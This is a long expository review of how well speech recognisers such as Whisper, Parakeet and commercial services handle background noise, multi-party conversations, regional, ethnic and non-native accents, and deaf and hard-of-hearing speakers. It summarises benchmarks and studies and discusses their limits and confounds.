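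Classifiers identified background sounds more accurately from Whisper's layers than from those of any other recogniser tested. In the other networks, the deeper layers held less and less information about the background, while Whisper's deepest layer still held plenty. A classifier using all the layers identified 90.2% of the sounds from Whisper, 82.2% from HuBERT X-Large and 78.5% from a version of wav2vec 2.0 built for robustness.

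For each sound, Gong and colleagues then measured how much Whisper's error rate rose when they lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 dB to −10 dB, and how well a classifier could identify the sound from Whisper's last layer. Whisper transcribed badly in the presence of sounds that the classifier identified poorly, but some sounds that the classifier identified easily also caused many transcription errors, probably because they overlapped too heavily with speech. Gong and colleagues concluded that being able to identify a sound is necessary but not sufficient for robustness to it. They propose that Whisper first encodes the type of noise and then uses that information to transcribe the speech.

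The evidence for the second half of that account is indirect, because a classifier can show that information is present in a network but not that the decoder uses it. Whisper could have learned to retain background sound for a different reason, since web captions sometimes include notes such as "[applause]" or "[music]". A direct test would erase the information about the noise from the encoder's output and check whether errors rise. Gong and colleagues still consider training for noise-invariance practical for anyone with little data, and claim only that a robust recogniser can work without it.

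A version of Whisper that builds on this finding both transcribes speech and labels background sounds, with less than 1% extra computation. This could help with captions.

### A benchmark of 114 distortions

Whisper's lead in pub noise does not extend to every kind of distortion. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) applied 114 distortions to clean audiobooks and TED talks, including real environmental noise at 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, simulated echo, filtering, and changes of speed and pitch. It also included real recordings of accented speech, dinner parties and meetings.

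Their basic measure is the rise in word error rate from clean to distorted speech. They divide that rise by an estimate of how much the distortion harmed the sound quality, so errors on slightly damaged audio count for more than errors on badly damaged audio. Every column below except the first shows this adjusted rise for English speech. Lower is better.

| System | Clean error rate | White noise | Environmental noise | Echo and room acoustics | Gatherings, close microphones | Gatherings, distant microphones | Average, all nine categories |
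|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 13.0 |
| Nvidia Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 1.6 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 39.8 | 48.3 | 15.0 |
| Nvidia Canary 1B | 6.0% | 2.7 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 36.7 | 45.7 | 17.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 26.0 | 19.0 | 37.3 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 42.4 |

Canary led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time but came fifth here, behind two sizes of Whisper and two versions of Parakeet. The modern systems perform similarly on added noise but differ a lot on echo, where Canary's adjusted loss was more than three times Whisper's. Simple audio processing, such as filtering and resampling, degraded Whisper large-v2 more (12.7) than environmental noise did, and degraded Parakeet less (8.7). Anyone choosing a recogniser for telephone calls should therefore test it on telephone audio.

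The losses from noise were small partly because the signal-to-noise ratio never went below 10 dB, the level at which Whisper overtook all its rivals in the pub test. The adjustment is also uncertain because it relies on software that predicts how people would rate the sound. *CHiME-9 ECHI* (Sutherland, Kuebert and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest to clean up cafeteria conversations for people with hearing loss, in which automatic measures did not reflect how well listeners did. The two projects may not have used the same measures, but predicted quality is an unreliable basis for deciding how much an error should count.

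Shah and colleagues also found that larger models lost less accuracy, while the number of training hours made only a minor difference. But hours are a crude measure of how varied the training audio is. Shah and colleagues suggest that Whisper's strength on echo may come from the range of rooms and recordings on the web. They note that Whisper achieved this with almost no data augmentation, the common practice of distorting training audio on purpose.

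Tolerating ordinary noise did not protect models against noise designed to cause errors. Shah and colleagues computed a faint disturbance for each recording to mislead a particular model. This raised the error rate of Whisper large-v2 by 53.6 points and that of wav2vec 2.0 large, the weakest system in the table, by 31.1 points.

### Dinner parties and meetings

The gatherings in that table reduced every system's accuracy far more than the added noise did. The CHiME (Computational Hearing in Multisource Environments) challenges, a series of research competitions, have also used recordings of real conversation since 2018, with microphones placed around the room. Earlier challenges mixed noise into one person's speech.

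*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 systems from nine teams in the seventh and eighth CHiME challenges. One set of recordings, CHiME-6, consists of dinner parties of two hours or more, where six groups of microphones record four friends as they cook, eat and move between rooms. Another, NOTSOFAR-1, consists of office meetings of about six minutes with four to eight people. A system has to work out who spoke when (diarisation) as well as what they said. A word counts as correct only if the system assigns it to the right speaker and places it within five seconds of the right time.

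The lowest error rates were above 30% on the dinner parties and about 11% on the office meetings. Whisper's 25.5% on CHiME-6, in the previous section, is not comparable because that test did not require identifying who was speaking. Overlapping speech can't explain the difference between the two settings, since it made up 26.7% of the time in the dinner party test recordings and 29.6% in the meeting ones. The dinner parties had kitchen noise, several rooms and very informal speech.

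Most systems first estimated who was speaking at each moment, then used that estimate and the differences between microphones to extract each voice, and finally ran a recogniser on the result. A mistake in the first step affects the other two. If the system decides there are five people at a table of four, it will split one person's words between two speakers. One team's CHiME-7 system was the best on the dinner parties but had trouble with two-person interviews, where it counted too many people because its developers had tuned it too closely to the parties. When the organisers supplied the correct speaker times, error rates on the dinner parties fell noticeably, so some of the errors came from misjudging who was speaking when.

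Several microphones help because a voice reaches each of them at a slightly different time and loudness. *Summary of the NOTSOFAR-1 Challenge* (2025) describes one track of the meeting challenge with a single audio channel and another with a known arrangement of one central microphone and six around it. Cornell and colleagues note that the single-channel results were slightly worse. Microphone position can matter more than the number of microphones. In the interview recordings, the gap between the best- and worst-placed microphones was about 10 dB.

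These scores come from elaborate systems. *Microphone Array geometry-independent Multi-Talker Distant ASR* (Kamo, Tawara and colleagues, 2025) describes one entry with an average error 63% lower than the challenge baseline's. It used four recognisers built on Whisper and another pretrained model, WavLM. The team's lightweight version used one recogniser but still took about 2.5 seconds to process each second of audio, before any optimisation. A phone app that sends a single recording to Whisper does none of this extra processing.

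A poor transcript is enough for some purposes. When Cornell and colleagues had language models summarise the office meetings, some transcripts with error rates above 50% produced summaries roughly as good as those from the best transcripts. A summary can be good despite many wrong words if the topic is clear, but a dosage has to be transcribed correctly.

#### Several conversations at one table

The ninth challenge, whose results came out in 2026, went further by putting several conversations in one room. For *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025) used a single 360-degree camera and its built-in microphone to record up to eight people seated around a table, holding up to four conversations at once. The system must transcribe each person separately.

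Recognisers that used only audio had error rates above 100%. Adding video of the speaker's lips brought the best ready-made system's error rate down to 55.4%, and fine-tuning that system on similar conversations brought it down to 49.9%. Most of the remaining errors were insertions, many of which were presumably words a neighbour said rather than words nobody said.

*BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge* (Klement, Polok and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects Nvidia's Parakeet v2 to a lip-reading network. At each moment, a learned gate between 0 and 1 sets how much the system relies on the sound versus the target speaker's mouth. The team reduced the error rate on the development recordings to 33.7% and came second in the final ranking, 0.16 points of word error rate behind the winner.

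The team tested what kind of training data helps. It had only 5.6 hours of real party recordings for training, so it made about 1,500 hours of artificial mixtures by overlaying several people's speech. Without the mixtures, the error rate was 38.2%. With the mixtures and some overlaid meeting recordings, but no real party recordings, it was 37.9%. Adding those meeting recordings to the full recipe raised the error rate very slightly, to 33.9%, which the team attributes to the mismatch with the party recordings and to the old, low-quality video.

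How the software cuts up the audio mattered more than any of this. When a separate program passed on only the moments when the target speaker seemed to be talking, the same recogniser's error rate doubled to 67.9%, because it had trained on segments of about 50 seconds and now received segments of under five. All these figures are slightly too high because the organisers had attached the wrong transcripts to two speakers in the development set. The team found the mistake but left it in its scores to keep them comparable.

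### Does noise widen the gaps between speakers?

A recogniser that does worse with some speakers in a quiet room might do even worse with them in a noisy one. Testing this requires varying both the noise and the speaker, as Shah and colleagues did for language and sex. Whisper's losses were larger in Spanish than in English for almost every kind of distortion. For example, Whisper large-v2's adjusted loss from environmental noise was 12.3 in Spanish and 3.1 in English. The test sets are not perfectly matched, because the Spanish one used only audiobooks and the English one also used talks, but the larger losses in Spanish are consistent with a model trained mostly on English. There is less evidence for many smaller languages. *ASR Under Noise* (Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues, 2025) studied Javanese and Sundanese because the strong results in those languages came from clean recordings.

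Neither sex had consistently higher error rates. Averaged over models and distortions, error rates were higher for women in the English and Spanish audiobooks, and higher for men in the TED talks, the Common Voice recordings and the AMI meetings. If noise itself affected one sex's voices more, the difference should go the same way in every collection, so it more likely comes from the particular women and men recorded in each one.

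Shah and colleagues did not test noise and accent together. To isolate the effect of accent, they chose accented recordings that a quality estimator rated as clean, and they added noise only to audiobooks and talks. Their results therefore can't be used to determine whether café noise causes more errors for a Vietnamese-accented speaker than for a native one. There is reason to expect that it would, because noise leaves the decoder with less usable sound to correct a wrong guess about an unfamiliar pronunciation.

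Any such study would also have to define "more". Suppose noise raises one group's error rate from 4% to 8% and another's from 10% to 18%. The gap between the groups widens from 6 percentage points to 10, but the ratio of their error rates falls from 2.5 to 2.25. The gap is the better guide to how many extra corrections the second group has to make.

Against the same background noise, a quieter voice has a lower SNR. Parkinson's disease, for instance, often makes a person speak more softly. If everyone else in a recording is at 10 dB, someone whose voice is 6 dB quieter will be at 4 dB, which is a disadvantage even if the recogniser handles every voice equally well.

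## Regional, ethnic and non-native accents

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, including its vowels, consonants, rhythm and melody. It changes the speech itself, whereas noise and echo degrade speech after it leaves the speaker's mouth. Everyone has an accent, although people tend to use the word only for accents unlike their own. A dialect differs in grammar and vocabulary as well as pronunciation. A non-native accent carries over pronunciation habits from a different first language.

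Accent labels are less precise than definitions of accent. For *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023) asked speakers to describe their own accents, and a linguist then standardised the answers. "Scottish (Fife)" became "Scottish English", and people who had written answers like "fluent" got a label based on where they had lived. The team stresses that such labels are not definitive, because accent is partly a matter of identity. The label "native" is just as imprecise. Many Indians and Nigerians use English every day from childhood, yet most tests count them as second-language speakers.

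### How a different pronunciation becomes a wrong word

A recogniser learns which sounds go with which words from its training audio, and it makes more mistakes when a speaker's sounds differ from the ones in that audio. Many differences come from sounds missing in the speaker's first language. Spanish has one vowel where English has two, as in "ship" and "sheep". Vietnamese syllables never end in a cluster of consonants, so a Vietnamese nurse who says "please take two tablets at noon" may drop the "s" from "tablets", and the transcript may read "tablet". Linguists can predict some of these errors from the sounds of the first language.

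Stress and rhythm also affect recognition. English speakers shorten unstressed syllables, while French and Spanish speakers tend to give every syllable similar weight. If a speaker stresses both halves of "tablets", the recogniser may write "tab lets", which counts as a substitution and an insertion.

Dialects differ in grammar as well as pronunciation. In African American English, a dialect with its own consistent rules, speakers can leave out "is" or "are" wherever standard English would allow a contraction, as in "They walking too fast". If the recogniser adds "are", that counts as one inserted word against four spoken ones, an error rate of 25%. Transcription errors can also change the meaning. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites earlier work in which "be comin'", which describes something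 habitual, risked being transcribed as "became".

Vocabulary causes errors even when the pronunciation is clear. Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) observe in *AfriSpeech-200* that recognisers fail on names such as Ogochukwu and Uwimana but do very well on Lauren and Bryan. Many linguists class the varieties furthest from standard English as separate languages. *TRIDENT* (2025), which describes a system for Caribbean emergency calls, reports that Whisper's large model had an error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois, and that a smaller version had an error rate of 30% after fine-tuning.

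A recogniser that handles many languages can also mistake the language. Whisper guesses it before writing the first word, and a wrong guess can ruin the whole transcript. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) measured how often Whisper's small model correctly identified English, using 1,000 clips for each of these accents:

| Accent | Clips identified as English |
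|---|---|
| Canadian | 99.9% |
| Hong Kong | 98.8% |
| United States | 98.5% |
| Scottish | 96.8% |
| Welsh | 91.8% |
| Southern African | 83.1% |
| Singaporean | 75.2% |
| Filipino | 74.5% |
| Malaysian | 61.4% |

The model recognized Hong Kong English as well as American English, so distance from an American accent can't fully explain the differences in accuracy. Speakers in Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines often mix English with other languages, which may have confused the model. Larger models probably identify the language more accurately, and users can avoid the problem by setting the language by hand.

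### The 2020 study of Black and white Americans

The best-known measurement of an accent gap predates Whisper. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers came from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, North Carolina. The white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. The team used 2,141 excerpts from each group, averaging 17 seconds, and matched the two sets on speaker age, gender and clip length.

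The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest rate (41%), followed by Black women (30%), white men (21%) and white women (17%). The gap was larger for unusable transcripts, those with an error rate above 50%, which made up 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

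Recognisers of that period usually combined an acoustic model, which matched sounds to words, with a language model, which estimated how likely each sequence of words was. Koenecke and colleagues tried to work out which part was responsible for the gap between the two groups. Every system's vocabulary covered 98% to 99% of the words that either group used, so vocabulary was not the problem.

The companies' language models were secret, so the team substituted three public ones and measured their perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next words at each point. GPT-2, the most capable of the three, had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers' sentences should have been slightly easier to predict. The team attributes this partly to a smaller range of words in the interviews with Black speakers. Some dialect phrases were much harder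 to predict, however. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor".

Finally, the team compared error rates on 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The rates were 13% to 28% for Black speakers, depending on the system, and 7% to 12% for white speakers. Since the words were identical, Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were failing on pronunciation and rhythm, probably because they had trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

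The identical phrases are good evidence that pronunciation matters, but weaker evidence that grammar doesn't, because choosing only phrases that both groups said leaves out most of the dialect's grammar. Averaged over the five systems, the ratio between the groups' error rates stayed at about two on these phrases, but the gap fell from 16 percentage points to 10. Some of that fall may be because short, common phrases are easier to recognize from any speaker.

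#### Dropped consonants and missing verbs

Mojarad and Tang measured a feature of pronunciation and a feature of grammar separately, using 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from a larger version of the same collection of interviews with African Americans. In each utterance, the speaker could have simplified a final pair of consonants ("test" to "tes'") or left out "is" or "are". Mojarad and Tang ran the utterances through five models of three designs.

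Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than simplifying the consonants. The simplified consonants mostly affected the word they were in, and significantly raised the overall error rate in only one of the five models. When both features occurred together, their effects added up and did not seem to make each other worse, although a moderate interaction remains possible.

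This is compatible with the 2020 result if the frequency of each kind of feature is considered. The excerpts that Koenecke and colleagues annotated by hand averaged 47 words, with 3.5 dialect features of pronunciation and 0.5 of grammar. A missing verb causes more errors than a dialect pronunciation does, but most utterances aren't missing a verb.

In Mojarad and Tang's tests, larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Text data may be part of the reason. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in open collections for training language models, and that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English. Recognisers that use a language model as their decoder inherit that imbalance.

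### Whisper and the world's English

Sanabria and colleagues built their collection because most test sets were recordings of Americans reading aloud or talking on old telephone lines. They recorded almost 40 hours of video calls between friends, covering more than 40 accents and 51 first languages. Professional transcribers wrote the reference transcripts.

Whisper's large model had an error rate of 19.7% on these calls and 2.7% on clean audiobooks. The rates were 18.7% and 3.8% for a commercial system from an unnamed company, and 36.1% and 2.9% for a version of wav2vec 2.0. Accent alone does not explain these gaps, because friends on a call also interrupt each other and talk fast, and the software saved both voices on a single channel. Comparing accents within the collection is more informative. All the models did worse with Jamaican, Nigerian and Indian English, though Whisper and the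 commercial system performed more evenly across accents than wav2vec 2.0. Sanabria and colleagues broke down the results only for native varieties, because the second-language speakers had learned English at such different ages and in such different places that grouping them would have meant little.

Graham and Roll (2024), in *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, found that Whisper was more accurate on American and Canadian accents than on British and Australian ones, and more accurate on native accents than on non-native ones. Among non-native speakers, its error rate varied with the type of first language and with how well the person spoke English.

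The largest test of African accents is by Olatunji and colleagues, who collected 200 hours of English from 2,463 speakers in 13 countries, about two-thirds of it from Nigeria. Contributors, most of them paid, read sentences from a screen, and 62% of the recordings were of medical text because the team wanted to help doctors who dictate notes. The table shows the error rates their 2023 paper gives for the test recordings, which cover 108 accents, and, where available, for clean American audiobooks.

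| System | Audiobooks | African accents, general text | African accents, medical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 16.7% | 24.0% | 37.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | – | 34.0% | 44.4% |
| Amazon | – | 35.4% | 53.6% |
| Google | 13.2% | 53.4% | 62.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 5.1% | 53.3% | 69.4% |

These figures overstate the effect of accent for some systems. Whisper's 16.7% error rate on audiobooks is six times the rate OpenAI reported for the same test, probably because the scoring here counted punctuation and digits, which Whisper writes and the audiobook references lack. The medical and general sentences in the African recordings do include punctuation and numbers, so this scoring penalised wav2vec 2.0, which writes plain words, on African speech but not on audiobooks. The contributors also read punctuation marks aloud, as a doctor dictating would, and a system that writes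 out "comma" makes an error each time.

Error rates differ widely between African accents, whichever scoring method is used. An off-the-shelf Whisper model had an error rate of 14.2% on Afrikaans speakers, 19.2% on Swahili speakers, 32.7% on Yoruba speakers and 35.8% on Hausa speakers. The Afrikaans figure is based on only 49 clips, but the Swahili and Yoruba figures are based on about 500 each.

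### Why reading and conversation give different gaps

Most accent tests use read speech because it is cheap to collect and the script serves as the reference transcript. But read speech leaves out part of what makes a dialect hard to recognise. Someone who says "they walking" to a friend will read "they are walking" from a screen, and many people move towards a standard pronunciation when they read. Sanabria and colleagues used conversations between acquaintances for this reason.

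Disfluency also makes non-native speakers' conversation harder to transcribe. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites findings that second-language learners fill pauses more than twice as often as native speakers, and that Whisper correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words. Whisper's normaliser deletes "um" before scoring, but half-finished words and restarted sentences still affect the score. Metzger and colleagues found that some of the latest systems had gaps between standard and minority accents of about 10 percentage points on simple scripted sentences and about 20 points on unscripted speech.

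Reading aloud can also widen an accuracy gap. Learners may stumble over words they would never use in conversation, and a script full of names and drug names, as in the African recordings, tests vocabulary as much as accent.

As with added noise, harder material can widen the absolute gap between two groups' error rates while lowering their ratio. A study that reports only the ratio could therefore make recognition look fairer on conversation than on easier material.

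Neither kind of recording captures how people talk to a speech recogniser that often gets their words wrong. In a study that Mojarad and Tang cite, African Americans reported changing the way they spoke in order to be recognised. That lowers the measured error rate, because the speakers have already adapted to the recogniser.

### Newer systems

In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) tested 40 recognisers on clips from online videos. They work at Hume AI, which sells voice technology. Its accent test has 230 clips, ten for each of 23 accents, and at least three people checked each transcript.

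The systems that the team compared in detail had lower error rates on native speakers than on non-native speakers, with gaps from 2.2 percentage points for ElevenLabs' Scribe to 8.0 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. Many systems had their highest error rates on second-language speakers from countries where English has an official or everyday role, such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines. The ten best systems had error rates of 6.6% to 13.0% on this group, roughly 1.5 to 2 times their rates of 4.4% to 7.0% on native speakers. The ten clips per accent total under three minutes of audio, too little to rank individual accents, but the pooled groups are large enough to show which have higher error rates.

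Ayllon and colleagues found it more revealing to compare native with non-native speakers than standard American speakers with everyone else, because "everyone else" mixes native accents that are easy to recognize with non-native accents that are hard. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in systems that transcribe speech sounds instead of words. Error rates were near or slightly below average for most regional American groups and highest for non-native speakers from Asia and Latin America. Spelling and vocabulary matter much less in that task, which supports the view that a good part of the gap comes from how models process the sounds.

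Newer versions of Whisper have not always handled accents better. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented English from Common Voice, compared with 17.6% for the much smaller Whisper small. About half of the large model's errors were inserted words, often in repetitive loops, but it rarely inserted words with American or Canadian speakers. In the same study, the largest Qwen3-ASR model's error rates ranged only from 4.4% to 8.0% across accents.

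#### Accent and noise together

Accent may affect speech recognition much more in noise than in clean audio. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) mainly tests whether showing a model a speaker's face changes its transcript, but it also reports error rates by accent for audio alone. On clean audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 7.2% for Indian-accented English and 6.7% for American English. With added noise, the rates rose to 43.1% and 27.3%. The gap grew from 0.5 to about 16 percentage points, and the ratio from 1.1 to 1.6.

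The margins of error for the two noisy results overlap, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In the same noise, Gemini also had a higher error rate on British English (34.3%) than on American English, so the extra difficulty is not confined to non-native speakers.

### Languages other than English

Researchers have measured regional and non-native accents far less in other languages. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of current dictation systems, found that most had error rates below 10% on European languages and Mandarin. On Hindi, error rates ran from 2.6% to 34.6%, and on Urdu several systems exceeded 85%. One likely cause of the Urdu errors is that systems mistake Urdu for Hindi, which sounds much like it in everyday speech, and write every word in the wrong script. Saudi and Emirati Arabic were hard for every system.

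A recogniser that does well on a standard language can do badly on its regional varieties. In Tay and colleagues' benchmark, Whisper had a 51% error rate on regional Mandarin. Balancing the training data across dialects does not always fix this. Mojarad and Tang cite work on Irish in which a recogniser trained on equal amounts of each dialect was still more accurate on some dialects than others.

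Dutch is one of the better-studied languages for non-native speech. Tests have found gaps by regional and non-native accent in several kinds of Dutch recogniser, including Whisper. Mojarad and Tang also cite an analysis of Dutch and Mandarin in which pronunciation differences explained only a fraction of the gaps between groups of speakers, and the remedies depended on the language and the type of model. Results from English are therefore an unreliable guide to how well a recogniser will transcribe, say, a Turkish speaker of German.

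### Is it the accent or the recording?

A gap in recognition accuracy between two sets of recordings may come from differences in microphones, rooms or topics rather than accents. Researchers call this confounding by provenance, and it is a fair objection to several of these studies.

Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that their white speakers all lived in California and their Black speakers in the eastern United States. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004. Princeville also had the most dialect features per word (0.19) and the highest median error rate (38%), so the effects of tape and dialect are hard to separate there.

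Washington and Rochester make a cleaner comparison, because interviewers recorded both digitally in 2016. The Washington speakers used nearly twice as many dialect features per word (0.088 against 0.047), and their median error rate was 31%, against 20% in Rochester. Rochester's rate was close to those of the white speakers in Sacramento (18%) and Humboldt County (15%). If something about the eastern recordings had caused the whole gap, Rochester's error rate should have been high too. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were just 13 speakers from Rochester.

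Tape recordings are a bigger problem for later studies that use the whole collection, because the collection now includes interviews from Detroit in 1966 and Washington in 1968 and 1969. Mojarad and Tang partly avoid this problem by comparing utterances within the collection instead of comparing it with recordings of white speakers made elsewhere.

When every speaker reads the same text, differences in topic can't explain differences in recognition accuracy. This is the case in the Speech Accent Archive, one of the sources Metzger and colleagues used, where everyone reads a paragraph that begins "Please call Stella". The archive sets rules for background noise and distance from the microphone, but many different researchers made the recordings, and their quality varies. Metzger and colleagues found sizeable gaps between accents in all eight of their test collections, which came from four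 separate projects. It is unlikely that speakers with minority accents happened to have worse microphones in every collection.

Accent comparisons in the African recordings are more vulnerable to differences in what speakers read. Whisper's error rate was 13.5 percentage points higher on medical text than on general text, so an accent whose speakers happened to read more medical sentences would seem harder to recognize than it is.

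### Have the gaps shrunk?

The gap in error rates between Black and white Americans has shrunk in percentage points, but the ratio between the rates has not. The table compares the 2020 results with two from 2026, listing the lower-error group first.

| Test | Error rates | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black Americans, five commercial systems, interviews (Koenecke and colleagues, 2020) | 19% and 35% | 16 | 1.8 |
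| The same systems on identical short phrases | 10% and 19% | 10 | 2.0 |
| White and Black Americans, larger Qwen3-ASR (Ginjala and colleagues, 2026) | 2.8% and 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| American and Indian accents, Gemini 2.5 Flash, clean audio (*Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio*, 2026) | 6.7% and 7.2% | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The studies used different recordings, so the table can't show how fast systems improved. But the fall in the gap between Black and white speakers, from 16 points to 5.7, is large enough to matter. In a transcript of 1,000 words, a Black speaker would have had about 160 more errors to correct than a white speaker in 2020, and about 57 more with the newer system. The ratio of Black to white speakers' error rates rose because errors fell by a larger proportion for white speakers.

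The best evidence on regional and non-native accents comes from Metzger and colleagues, who ran systems from 2021 to 2025 on the same recordings. In each collection, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between American and Vietnamese-accented English. Choosing the worst accent makes the gap larger than it would be for a typical minority accent, though it does not bias the trend over time in an obvious direction.

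The results are not very reassuring even in the two collections where the gap shrank significantly. In one, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had an error rate 10 points higher on it than on American English. In the other, which covers accents of the British Isles, the gap widened again over the last few releases and ended at its average for the whole period. Metzger and colleagues did not track the ratios between error rates. Even a small remaining gap would produce a large ratio, since error rates on American English were often close to zero.

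Progress was also less steady for minority accents. When a newer system did worse than an older one on the scripted recordings in L2-Arctic, a collection of non-native English, its error rate was higher by an average of 11.4 points for Vietnamese speakers and 3.9 points for Americans. Vietnamese speakers whose dictation software works well therefore have more reason than Americans to test an upgrade before accepting it.

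## Deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers

Hearing loss can change speech because people use their own hearing to learn speech sounds and to keep producing them accurately. Its effects vary more between speakers than those of an accent from a shared first language, such as Vietnamese. Researchers often write "d/Deaf" to cover both people with hearing loss (deaf) and members of signing communities with their own language and culture (Deaf). Some d/Deaf people have speech that strangers would not notice as different, some both speak and sign, and some rarely use their voices. Speech recognisers transcribe some d/Deaf speakers almost perfectly and get nearly every word wrong for others.

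### How hearing loss shapes speech

Most deaf people have normal control of their lips and tongue, but they lack some or all of the feedback from hearing. A speaker who can't hear a vowel has to rely on touch, memory and watching other people's faces to produce it. Faces show the lips closing for "p", "b" and "m", but not where the tongue is, whether the vocal cords are vibrating or whether air is escaping through the nose.

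The tongue touches very little during a vowel, so deaf speakers have little to feel and may pronounce "ship" and "sheep" alike. The sounds "t" and "d" look the same on a speaker's face because they differ mainly in what the vocal cords do. A deaf nurse who says "please take two tablets at noon" may therefore pronounce "two" like "do". The "s" at the end of "tablets" often goes missing because most of its energy is at high frequencies, which many people with hearing loss can't hear.

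A deaf or hard-of-hearing speaker's pitch may be unusually high or flat, or may jump within a word. When the soft palate, a flap at the back of the mouth, doesn't close off the nose at the right moments, vowels sound nasal and the "b" in "tablets" sounds more like "m". *Towards More Robust Speech Interactions for Deaf and Hard of Hearing Users* (Fok, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) also cites research that found deaf speech to be 1.5 to 2 times slower than hearing speech, because speakers lengthen vowels and add pauses.

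The size of these effects depends heavily on when a person lost their hearing. Someone who becomes deaf at 40 has decades of practice and may sound much the same for years, while a child born deaf has to learn to speak with little or no sound to copy. Audiologists call hearing loss prelingual if it began before the person learned to speak and postlingual if afterwards.

Hearing devices can also affect how intelligible a person's speech is. A hearing aid amplifies sound, while a cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the ear and stimulates the auditory nerve electrically. Zhang, Sebastian and Monaghan (2025), in *Automated Speech Intelligibility Assessment Using AI-Based Transcription*, cite older studies in which strangers understood only 19% to 20% of the speech of children with severe or profound hearing loss. In their own study, strangers understood five-year-olds who had received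 implants before the age of three about as well as they understood hearing children. Speech therapy and the amount a person speaks in daily life can also make a difference. Someone whose main language is a sign language may have few reasons to practise speaking.

The term "deaf accent" is misleading. Bigham, Kushalnagar and colleagues point out in *On How Deaf People Might Use Speech to Control Devices* that pronunciation varies widely from one deaf person to another, and even within one person's speech. Recordings of one Vietnamese speaker help a system recognise other Vietnamese speakers, but two deaf speakers may have much less in common, so a developer would need recordings of many more people to get the same benefit.

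### Four commercial systems and 24 deaf speakers

The most direct evidence on recent systems comes from *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance* (Zhao, Choi and colleagues, 2025), in the medical journal *The Laryngoscope*. The researchers tested services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, along with OpenAI's Whisper, on 850 recordings from a speech laboratory at the University of Memphis. The speakers were 24 d/Deaf and hard-of-hearing people and nine hearing people. The table gives error rates averaged over the four systems.

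| Speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Hearing | 5.0% |
| All d/Deaf and hard-of-hearing | 52.6% |
| High intelligibility | 9.5% |
| Medium intelligibility | 46.6% |
| Low intelligibility | 85.9% |
| Postlingual hearing loss | 37.1% |
| Prelingual hearing loss | 80.5% |
| Communicate by speech only | 19.7% |
| Communicate by speech and sign | 51.5% |
| Communicate mainly by sign | 70.2% |

The gap in error rates between d/Deaf and hearing speakers, almost 48 percentage points, is about three times the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found between Black and white Americans in 2020. But few d/Deaf speakers had error rates close to the group's average of 52.6%. Error rates varied with intelligibility, the share of a person's speech that human listeners understand. Systems made few errors with the most intelligible speakers, whose results Zhao and colleagues consider comparable to those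 of the hearing group. Transcripts of the least intelligible speakers would be useless for almost any purpose.

The three groupings of speakers probably overlap a great deal. People born deaf are more likely to sign and to have speech that strangers find hard to follow, so the same few people may account for the high figures in all three breakdowns. The results therefore can't show how much age at onset matters once intelligibility is taken into account. They also don't show that signing makes speech worse, because people who are often misunderstood have more reason to sign.

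The 850 files average about 26 per person, which is enough to give a fair picture of each individual, but there are too few speakers to represent deaf people in general. The 24 people are split into three groups, with an average of eight in each. The gap between 9.5% and 85.9% is so large that it is very unlikely to be an accident of who took part, but the exact figures could easily change with other volunteers.

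### How much has changed since 2017?

Glasser, Kushalnagar and Kushalnagar (2017), in *Feasibility of Using Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested a commercial Microsoft system on recordings from the National Technical Institute for the Deaf in Rochester, New York. The institute's collection covers 650 d/Deaf and hard-of-hearing people reading the Clarke sentences, a standard test. Each person reads ten sentences of ten syllables, and a speech pathologist counts how many of 50 chosen words are recognisable to give a score. About half the speakers scored under 40, and people unused to deaf speech generally can't follow speakers in that range.

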